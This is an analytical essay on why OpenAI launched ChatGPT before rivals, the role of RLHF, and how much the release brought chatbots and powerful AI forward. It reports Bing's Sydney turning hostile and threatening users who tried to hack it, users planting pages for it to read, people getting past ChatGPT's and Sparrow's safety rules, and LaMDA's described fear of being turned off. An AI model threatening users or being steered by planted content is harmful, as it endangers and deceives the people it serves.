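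Assistants that learned only from examples handled sensitive requests inconsistently. LIMA responded safely to about 80% of a small set of them, a rate no large company would have been happy with. When Han asked the prompted Llama 2 models for a brutal insult with swearing, both sizes sometimes refused politely and sometimes complied, and the larger model's insult was by far the nastier. Han attributed this to the mixed examples in the prompt, in which ChatGPT had refused requests that could have led to something offensive and answered harmless ones normally.

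But LIMA's training data included very few examples about safety, and the model wasn't meant to be a product. A company could have added many more, filtered the output as Google did with LaMDA, and kept adding examples as users found new problems. Meta made BlenderBot 3 far safer in roughly this way, without OpenAI's reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF didn't guarantee safety either, since people found ways around ChatGPT's safety training soon after its release.

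### Was Sydney a supervised chatbot?

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon learned that its internal name was Sydney. It was reasonably polite when they asked normal questions but could turn hostile when they argued with it, and it threatened some people who had tried to hack it.

Habryka cited this as new evidence against Christiano. He argued that if Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, then that method had produced a product that couldn't be sold, whereas ChatGPT could be. He also thought that abuse by users didn't make the comparison unfair, because trolls had been attacking ChatGPT for months with much less disastrous results.

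His argument depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney, and for this he relied on the writer Gwern. In the comments under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern proposed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry on sample dialogues, without RLHF. What Microsoft's own people said at the time fits this fairly well:

- Sarah Bird, who led the company's engineering work on responsible AI, described the safety training at the launch. Gwern quoted the description at length and saw in it only supervised learning, including a classifier to catch obvious problems such as violence.
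- Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on the Bing team, wrote that earlier versions of Sydney had been running for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, without a single complaint of this kind. The first had used one of Microsoft's own models. The new one used "the best model OpenAI has produced to date".
- According to Winaero's *Microsoft has revealed some details on ChatGPT creation*, OpenAI had supplied its new model in the summer of 2022.

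Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the model was GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that Sydney needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies. Gwern took this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but "more training" could mean any kind of training. Gwern later added that the whole theory had been confirmed. The theory is probably right, although Microsoft didn't say outright in any of these statements that Sydney hadn't gone through RLHF.

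Even so, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways, any of which could have made it more hostile. It had a newer and more capable base model. It could search the web and read the results, which eventually included articles about its own bad behaviour, and some users planted pages for it to find. Gwern also suspected that some of its training dialogues came from Microsoft's older chatbots, whose users enjoyed bickering with them.

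One commenter in the argument with Habryka thought that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did so less, although both were trained without RLHF. If supervised training itself made chatbots behave like Sydney, OpenAI's customers should have noticed something similar during 2022. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

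But Habryka was too quick to call Sydney economically unviable. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, since the worst exchanges tended to come late in long ones, and kept the chatbot online. People kept using it, so Sydney was a usable chatbot, though barely. With only supervised training (B), OpenAI would have been in a better position than Microsoft. It had contractors who wrote good conversations, and it had been selling a supervised model for most of a year without a similar scandal.

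## Why did nobody else release a ChatGPT-like product first?

Anthropic, Google and DeepMind all had chatbots by the autumn of 2022, but none had released its best one to the general public. Anthropic worried about starting a race and had never built a product. Google worried about its reputation and didn't think LaMDA was good enough, while DeepMind treated Sparrow as research. OpenAI had less to lose, and hardly anyone there expected ChatGPT to be popular. Most of the evidence comes from interviews after ChatGPT's success, and the people interviewed have an interest in being remembered as early or careful.

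### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training a new chatbot called Claude, according to *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, decided to keep testing Claude's safety internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

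Other accounts put Claude earlier. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, dates the first version's training to the spring of 2022. In a 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown remembered a version that staff could talk to in the messaging app Slack "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, which would be around the start of March 2022. About a minute later he placed the same period in the summer. The interview is transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*.

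These dates can all be right if "Claude" referred to a series of models. The work for Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF produced several versions of its assistant, so the Slack version may have been one of those, and a stronger model may have followed in the summer, but none of the accounts identifies the model. Anthropic's lead over ChatGPT was between three and nine months, depending on which version was good enough to count as a ChatGPT-like product.

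Brown's interviewers remembered having the chatbot in Y Combinator's Slack. Their account is useful because they didn't work for Anthropic, but they didn't give a date and may have been thinking of a later version. The April 2022 paper is better evidence and leaves little doubt that Anthropic had a capable assistant well before ChatGPT. It is harder to check Perrigo's statement that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, because Anthropic published no results in 2022 for a model of that name.

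### Why Anthropic waited

Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He suspected he had made the right decision, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

He gave much the same reason on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, and that a release might have left too little time to build them safely. Once someone else had started the race, Anthropic felt free to join it. He thought the company had probably lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

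Anthropic had explained the decision a little differently in 2023, saying that it chose to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This fits with wanting to avoid a race, since a company with that aim would try not to release a model far ahead of those already available.

Brown gave a less flattering account to Y Combinator, saying that Anthropic hadn't known whether a launch would be good for the world and hadn't really thought through how it would have an impact. It also hadn't known that a chatbot would be such a big deal. And it lacked the computers and software needed to serve large numbers of users. The company had put off building these for too long because it was unsure about launching, which Brown regarded as a mistake. Ben Mann, another founder, recalled in *Anthropic's Benjamin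 Mann* (2025) that he had started the product team and had to convince the whole company that it needed a product.

Brown's version deserves a good deal of weight, because people rarely invent stories in which they were disorganised. It is consistent with Amodei's, since doubts about launching were part of the reason nobody had built the servers. But it implies that if Amodei had chosen to release Claude in August 2022, Anthropic could perhaps have let in a few thousand people from a waiting list, and couldn't have coped with anything like the demand ChatGPT had in its first week.

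Amodei's explanation for why Anthropic later changed its mind may also be incomplete. The cryptocurrency firm FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022. Losing its biggest backer gave Anthropic a reason to start selling a product regardless of what its rivals were doing, but there is no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

### What stopped Google

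Google turned down its own chatbot team several times, starting at least two years before ChatGPT. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies partly on unnamed sources, but some of its main claims come from Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020.

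Daniel De Freitas began Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who joined him later, recalled that De Freitas got few staff of his own and recruited colleagues to help in their spare time. Some employees were nervous about the idea because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to praise Hitler in 2016. When Meena was ready, the team wanted to release it in some limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Nemade said Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

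The team kept trying to get LaMDA released. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access, then to put the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions. The two researchers also asked for a public demo, but executives wouldn't approve one. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but the audience saw only two recorded conversations, in which it played Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

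Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but didn't promise to release the chatbot, and they left in late 2021. Shazeer said in an interview published in January 2023 that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Their departure is the best evidence about Google because it happened a year before ChatGPT, so hindsight didn't influence it. The two gave up senior jobs, which shows that they thought people would want a chatbot and didn't expect Google to release one soon. It doesn't show that LaMDA was ready, since inventors tend to overrate their own work.

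### Was Google protecting its users or its business?

Google probably held back to protect both its reputation and its business. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives feared public demos might damage the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot could also worsen Google's long-running disputes with news companies, because people who get an answer in one paragraph have less reason to visit the websites it came from.

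At a staff meeting in early December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since LaMDA had existed for some time. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar capabilities, according to CNBC's report of the meeting, carried by Newsio (2022). Entrepreneur reported that Dean said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". He also said Google wanted to get the technology into real products.

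The executives were answering worried employees days after ChatGPT's launch, so they had reason to make Google's inaction sound deliberate. Still, a company trying to look good would be unlikely to say it had been protecting its reputation. James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave a more high-minded explanation at a conference that month. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that he spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

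Google had said similar things before ChatGPT came out. When Pichai presented LaMDA in 2021, two of the company's vice presidents wrote that minimising risks was their highest priority with such technologies. LaMDA also had real faults. In Google's own tests, it made factual claims that nobody could trace to a source. People who had used tools based on LaMDA told the Journal that it sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

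A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that was safe to use every day. That was a fair point, but Google's behaviour in early 2023 suggests the gap wasn't the only reason it hadn't released a chatbot. In a statement reported by Fortune (2023) on 1 February, a spokesperson said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. By then, Google had asked one of its teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. On 6 February it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

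LaMDA can't have improved very much in those two months, but Google now had more to lose by waiting. If Google had held LaMDA back only because it made too many mistakes, ChatGPT's success wouldn't have been a reason to release a chatbot that still made them.

Google's executives also seem to have underestimated how many people would want a chatbot. At the December meeting, Dean said that ChatGPT's approach "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022), before turning to its problems. He later admitted that Google had looked at chatbots too much from the point of view of search. But this was more management's failure than the whole company's, because De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues for years that chatbots would change how people searched the internet and used computers.

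### The Lemoine affair

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for offensive language, came to believe it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. In June 2022 he published conversations in which LaMDA described a fear of being turned off. A model trained on human conversation could easily write this without feeling anything. Google said his claims had no merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules, and it fired him the following month.

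Lemoine later told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. He said the company decided against it when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. Google announced AI Test Kitchen at that conference, so he presumably meant a less restricted release.

This story could be true, but Lemoine is its only named source, and it gives him a large part in the history of chatbots. The affair can't explain why Google had rejected Meena two years earlier, or why it had refused a public demo before De Freitas and Shazeer left. It also didn't stop Google from opening AI Test Kitchen in August, only two months after the worst of the publicity. At most, it made Google somewhat more cautious than it already was.

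### Sparrow

DeepMind has the simplest explanation, and it is the only one the company clearly gave before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues warned that Sparrow's rules weren't ready for a product, and their tests showed that people could still get Sparrow to break those rules.

In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that the company was considering releasing Sparrow in a private beta sometime that year. DeepMind was taking its time partly to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, which Sparrow could do but not yet reliably.

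It is hard to say whether DeepMind would have considered even a private beta of Sparrow if ChatGPT hadn't appeared. DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory and had no consumer product of its own to put a chatbot in. It also shared a parent company with Google, so a scandal about Sparrow could have hurt Google too.

### OpenAI's low-key launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the tweet, quoted by Fortune, Altman said the company had launched ChatGPT and invited people to try talking with it. In the blog post, OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and said the aim was to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses.

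OpenAI's team had reasons to be modest about ChatGPT. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and it made things up. The launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved didn't notice it, including some who worked on safety, according to the Atlantic article that Willison quotes. Staff later put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers.

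OpenAI announced ChatGPT plainly on the day of its release, and employees' bets on the number of users were low. Both suggest that people aren't exaggerating how surprised they were by its success, even though an accidental triumph makes a better story.

Launching was also much easier for OpenAI than for the others. It already ran its models for paying customers, so it had the servers and software that Anthropic lacked. Outsiders had been using similar models for most of a year, which gave OpenAI a fair idea of what could go wrong. It had no search business to protect, and few people would be shocked if a start-up's "research preview" made an arithmetic mistake. OpenAI therefore faced a smaller risk than Google and didn't need to be bolder to launch. It also didn't foresee how much attention ChatGPT would bring.

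### Did OpenAI hurry because of Anthropic?

OpenAI may have hurried to release ChatGPT before Anthropic released a chatbot. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic went around OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. According to three people who had been at OpenAI, its leaders then told staff in November 2022 that they had to launch a chatbot within weeks.

If these people were right about both the rumour and the rush, it is plausible that the rumour caused the rush, but OpenAI had other reasons to launch, such as learning how people used a chatbot before it released GPT-4. In a stronger version of the story, which circulated online in 2023, OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demo of Claude. One of the people who repeated this rumour gave it only about a 30% chance of being true.

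Fear of Anthropic may well explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November instead of, say, February, but it probably doesn't explain why OpenAI had a chatbot to launch. The underlying model and most of the method were months old by then, and the conversations that trainers wrote for ChatGPT would have been difficult to commission and use in a few weeks.

Anthropic kept Claude private to avoid a race. If the rumour did affect ChatGPT's release date, this partly failed, because a competitor heard about Claude and hurried. Even so, a leak to one rival does less to start a race than a free public website does, and ChatGPT's release set off the rush of investment.

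### Which claims have support from 2022 or earlier?

| Claim | Evidence from before ChatGPT | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had a good assistant | Its April 2022 paper | Several interviews |
| Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race | Private remarks about being careful with releases, which people recalled later | Anthropic's statement in 2023, then Amodei in 2024 and 2026 |
| Anthropic wasn't ready to serve the public | None known | Brown in 2025 |
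| Google's leaders refused a wider release | De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 | Nemade and unnamed employees in 2023 |
| Google feared for its reputation | Public statements about risk, but not about reputation | Dean in December 2022, unnamed employees in 2023 |
| Lemoine's claims stopped a release | None known | Lemoine alone |
| DeepMind considered Sparrow unfinished | Its September 2022 paper | Hassabis in January 2023 |
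| OpenAI expected little | The wording of the announcement on launch day | Several employees |
| Rumours about Anthropic hurried OpenAI | None known | Three unnamed people in 2023 |

The claims about what each company had built are better supported than the claims about why it waited, because companies publish papers about their models but seldom about their reasons for holding them back. Anthropic's motive is the least certain. People who knew its staff in 2022 disagree about whether the talk of careful releases amounted to a policy or was just general thinking about strategy. However, Anthropic gave its explanation within four months of ChatGPT's launch and has hardly changed it since. It also did hold Claude back, and lost a lot by doing so. Caution was very likely one of the main reasons for the delay, and the lack of a product was nearly as important.

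In Google's case, caution and misjudged demand are hard to separate as explanations. An executive who thinks few people want a chatbot will see little point in risking a scandal to release one, but may accept that risk once a million people have signed up for a competitor's. LaMDA was also unfinished, but so was ChatGPT. Sparrow comes closest to a case where the product simply wasn't finished.

RLHF doesn't explain why some companies launched before others. Anthropic and DeepMind both used it and kept their models private, while OpenAI had been selling a supervised model to developers for much of 2022. RLHF could have mattered more at Google, where the stated objection was safety and better training might have reduced some of the concern. But Google's leaders accepted an imperfect chatbot as soon as they faced a competitor.

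Some reasons for waiting would also have lasted longer than others. DeepMind and Google were already working on their models' faults, and Anthropic could have built its servers within months. But the fear of starting a race and the belief that few people wanted a chatbot had no natural end. If OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT (A), these two reasons might have kept Anthropic and Google waiting until another company succeeded, most likely Character.AI, which was already open to the public.

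## By how much time did OpenAI bring usable chatbots forward?

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT (A), the public would probably have got a usable chatbot between three months and a year later. OpenAI's RLHF research brought usable chatbots forward by less than the release did, perhaps a few months, because the company could have launched a chatbot with supervised training alone.

This question is separate from how much sooner the world will get AI far more powerful than ChatGPT, though people often confuse the two. If chatbots had arrived six months later, powerful AI would have been delayed by less than six months, because researchers and chip makers would have kept working in the meantime. The two people who have argued about this in most detail estimate that powerful AI would have been delayed by weeks.

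### The launches of early 2023

| Date | Launch | Days after ChatGPT | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google announced Bard | 68 | Testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft opened the new Bing | 69 | People on a waiting list |
| 14 March | Anthropic offered Claude more broadly | 104 | Businesses on request, and users of the Poe app |
| 21 March | Google opened Bard | 111 | People on a waiting list in the US and the UK |

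Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so it wasn't an independent rival, though Microsoft (2023) suggested using it to write emails and plan holidays. Anthropic developed its own model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), the company had spent a few months testing it with partners such as Notion and Quora, and ordinary people could talk to it through Poe, Quora's chat app.

Google launched Bard in a hurry. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that the announcement came only a week after Pichai had promised investors something "very soon". When Bard opened six weeks later, Hsiao and Collins (2023) described it in *Try Bard and share your feedback* as a lightweight version of LaMDA with a cap on conversation length. In their own example, Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

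ChatGPT changed what other companies did, so the 104 days between its release and Claude's don't reliably measure OpenAI's lead. ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that no consumer application had ever grown faster. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

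The UBS estimate may be much too high because it relied on Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, put more trust in a figure of just over 30 million users after two months, from two people with knowledge of the numbers. Even at that figure, ChatGPT gained about 15 million users a month, while TikTok averaged 11 million a month on the way to its first 100 million. With either figure, rivals could no longer believe that few people wanted a chatbot.

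Pichai more or less admitted that ChatGPT had hurried Google. "Maybe timelines changed, given the moment in the industry," he said in April 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Google CEO says ChatGPT AI rival is coming*. ChatGPT probably didn't slow Google or Anthropic down, so without it both would presumably have taken longer to release usable chatbots.

The public might not have had to wait for either of them. Character.AI was already open and could have added everyday tasks, and OpenAI had its own plans. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* describes a similar plan to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. If OpenAI had kept to the March launch, the public would have waited about three and a half months longer and got a better chatbot.

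Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very enthusiastic about it.

### What people from Google have said

Pichai has given at least two estimates of when Google would have launched a chatbot if ChatGPT had not come out first. In 2025 he said it would probably have been "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said about nine months. Nine months after ChatGPT's release was the end of August 2023, so on that estimate ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by about five months.

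A chief executive would rather say the company was nine months behind than admit it missed the idea, so the true gap may well be longer. Google's leaders had been turning down their own chatbot team since at least 2020. Mustafa Suleyman, who left Google and co-founded the start-up Inflection AI, remembers being frustrated that "we couldn't launch LaMDA", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO says Google nearly launched ChatGPT before OpenAI*. He now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, which gives him a reason to remember Google as slow. But his departure also led to another company that wanted to launch a chatbot.

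Pichai also said on Cheeky Pint that Google had restricted LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen because it had no complete version trained with RLHF, and that the version he saw was too toxic to release. This is the most direct evidence that a lack of RLHF held a rival back, but he was speaking four years later, and his account fits poorly with Google opening Bard within four months of ChatGPT. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google was using human feedback to improve Bard, but they didn't say whether that meant RLHF. Google either added RLHF quickly once it had a reason to, or found that it could launch without it.

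### Why the first launch can come early

The public's wait depends on the fastest company, and with several companies in the running the fastest can be much quicker than the average. Suppose Google and Anthropic would each have taken 12 months on average to launch a usable chatbot, and Character.AI 24 months to turn its entertainment site into a general assistant. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the companies decide independently, and that each one's chance of launching in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited. (Statisticians call such waits exponentially distributed.) The chance that nobody has launched after $t$ months is then

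$$P(T>t)=e^{-t/12}\times e^{-t/12}\times e^{-t/24}=e^{-5t/24}$$

The average wait for the first launch is $24/5=4.8$ months, although each company on its own averages at least a year. There's only an 8% chance that no company has launched after 12 months.

If Google and Anthropic hold back indefinitely, only Character.AI is left and the average wait is 24 months. The chance of waiting more than a year rises to 61%.

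In reality they might have held back for related reasons, such as believing that a chatbot wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose each has a 50% chance of holding back indefinitely. The average wait is 4.8 months if neither does, 8 months if only one does and 24 months if both do.

| How Google and Anthropic decide | Neither holds back | One does | Both do | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 25% | 50% | 25% | 11.2 months |
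| Always the same way | 50% | 0% | 50% | 14.4 months |

Each company is as cautious in the second row as in the first, but the public waits three months longer because one company's boldness is less likely to make up for the other's caution. A public failure could easily have had this effect. Without ChatGPT, the most recent well-known launch would have been Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days.

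Assuming a constant monthly chance of launching also makes the first launch look too early. A company that is fixing faults and building servers gets closer to launching every month, so its launch date is less random than the assumption implies. In the extreme case, where Google and Anthropic each need exactly 12 months, the first launch comes after 12 months instead of 4.8.

### Without the release, or without RLHF

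The same arithmetic gives rough delays for the three counterfactuals. The inputs are still invented, so comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any one number.

| World | Assumption | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT release (A) | OpenAI launches with GPT-4 instead | 3.5 months |
| | OpenAI never launches, rivals decide separately and none holds back | 4.8 months |
| | OpenAI never launches, Google and Anthropic share their caution | 14.4 months |
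| Only supervised training at OpenAI (B) | One chance in five that the chatbot fails | 2.9 months |
| | An even chance that it fails | 7.2 months |
| No safety-motivated RLHF anywhere (C) | One chance in five that the chatbot fails | 3.6 months |
| | An even chance that it fails | 9 months |

The rows for the world without the release (A) leave out Microsoft, which already had OpenAI's newest model and was testing chatbots abroad. If Microsoft would have taken six months on average, the first launch comes after 2.7 months, or after 4.8 months if Google and Anthropic hold back indefinitely. Their caution therefore matters much less once Microsoft is included. These estimates assume that OpenAI would have let Microsoft release its model while keeping its own chatbot private. OpenAI was short of money and depended on Microsoft's computers, so it wasn't in a strong position to refuse.

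If OpenAI had done only supervised training (B), it could have launched on the same day, so there would have been no delay unless the chatbot misbehaved so badly that OpenAI withdrew it. The delay in the table is the chance of such a failure multiplied by the 14.4 months that rivals are then assumed to take. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the public and OpenAI would have tolerated a supervised chatbot. They probably would have, since customers had used a supervised model for most of 2022 without a scandal. A one-in-five chance of failure is therefore more reasonable than an even chance.

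Removing RLHF everywhere (C) also weakens OpenAI's rivals. The calculation drops Anthropic and doubles Google's average to 24 months, assuming Pichai was right about needing RLHF. If OpenAI's chatbot fails, the next one comes after 12 months, or 24 if Google holds back, which averages 18 months at even odds. The total delay is only a little longer than in (B), because OpenAI still has GPT-3.5 and the contractors who wrote its example conversations. If GPT-3 would have come later without the hope of using human feedback, that delay is added to the total.

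### Christiano and Habryka on powerful AI

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about both RLHF's role in ChatGPT and how far ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's value and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he thought RLHF was mostly responsible.

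Christiano thought this was far too much to attribute to one product. Investors were also responding to GPT-3, Google's models and start-ups that were already making money from language models, and all of these effects together couldn't exceed the total. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had underestimated language models, and that people would have found this out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

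Habryka defended his figure step by step:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. That total could vary by about half, depending on market conditions and on how well products did.
3. Products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of this, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product yet.

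Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly, and was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5% in the total. He also pointed out something in Habryka's favour. Independent causes don't simply add up, because some push investment up while others push it down. If 100 causes each move it by $10 billion in a random direction, the typical combined change is

$$\sqrt{100\times 10^2}=100$$

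That is $100 billion, not $1,000 billion, so there is room for many causes as large as the one Habryka claimed.

The remaining disagreement was about time. Christiano thought 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to count three to five times as much as most AI spending because it would be aimed more directly at AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which accounts for a good part of the difference between their estimates. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he expected the extra investment to attract further investment.

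These estimates are for the release (A), and Habryka and Christiano would credit RLHF with very different shares of them. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained with supervised learning instead would have had a very similar effect, so his figure for RLHF would be close to zero. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

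Habryka mistakenly wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that ChatGPT hadn't been inevitable. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the gap was two and a half years. The longer gap strengthens Habryka's argument about the release, because other companies had an extra year to launch something similar and didn't. It also supports Christiano's reply about RLHF, which was that the underlying models improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. There was more time for those improvements, so RLHF need not account for as much of ChatGPT's success.

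### Was $10 billion too much?

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when UBS published its figure of 100 million users. If the real number was closer to 30 million, at least some of that increase was unwarranted.

Another participant thought his total for AI investment was inflated. The participant calculated that if four big technology companies spent $50 billion each, each could hire about 55,000 people, when their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them, so an increase of 2 to 5% would be worth only $1 billion to $2.5 billion.

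Later spending makes Habryka's $10 billion look more reasonable. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Google had raised its capital spending from $30 billion to about $180 billion a year. If the rise was steady over four years, spending grew by $37.5 billion each year. Had it started three and a half months later, when GPT-4 came out, Google would have spent about $11 billion less in each of those years. Some of this money is for things other than AI, and Google would have had reasons to spend more even without a rival's chatbot, but the estimate also leaves out other companies' spending.

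It is harder to convert a change in investment into a delay to AGI. If the investment boom had started three and a half months later and then followed the same course, AGI would come at most about 15 weeks later, which is near the top of Habryka's range. The delay would probably be shorter, because chips would have been better by the time the money arrived, and Christiano expected companies that had underestimated AI for longer to then catch up faster. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, a delay of between a few weeks and three months seems most likely.

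Habryka worried at least as much about which companies would be racing. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that a sudden shock might increase public support for regulation. An estimate in weeks doesn't measure these possible effects on regulation.

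### What if there had been no OpenAI at all?

Some estimates are much longer, but they usually assume the absence of much more than ChatGPT or RLHF. One forum commenter guessed that a chatbot like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI had neither scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 nor invested in RLHF, but admitted that this was only a rough estimate. Seven years looks far too long, because Google had Meena before GPT-3 came out and announced LaMDA a year after GPT-3's release. However, GPT-3 may have encouraged Google to make LaMDA so large.

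The same commenter used two deliberately extreme cases to explain when a late chatbot means late AGI. If only the price of computing matters, AGI arrives on the same date whether or not anybody builds a chatbot first. If progress depends on discoveries that must come one after another, a discovery three years late makes AGI three years late. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case, but Christiano's estimates make more sense if it is closer to the first.

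David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, published an alternative history in 2025 that goes further. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, never speaks to the people who in reality founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so those laboratories never exist. Large language models appear in 2021 as an obscure service for cloud computing customers. Hardly anyone trains them on human preferences, because it is expensive and customers can block offensive words themselves.

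In this story the public learns about language models in 2025. Companies reach the amount of computation used for GPT-3.5 that same year, about three years later than OpenAI did. By then computing is much cheaper, and nobody has spent the intervening years arguing about safety. By 2028 the world has nearly caught up with the progress described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. The delay is about three years for chatbots but perhaps only a year for powerful AI, and the last stage of development is more dangerous because it is faster.

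Manheim says that a story isn't evidence. One critic thought that a world without Yudkowsky would look much more like ours, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Thinking machines were already common in philosophy classes and science fiction, so as neural networks improved, people would have tried to build better chatbots anyway. Manheim replied that people too easily assume technology is predetermined, citing solar power, which he said was abandoned for a couple of decades despite being within reach.

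Another critic suggested that a company selling artificial companions might have rediscovered large language models, then made them bigger when its users wanted help with essays and homework. The critic later doubted this, but Character.AI's founders had already left Google to give the public a chatbot. Manheim's scenario depends on people like them staying quiet until 2025.
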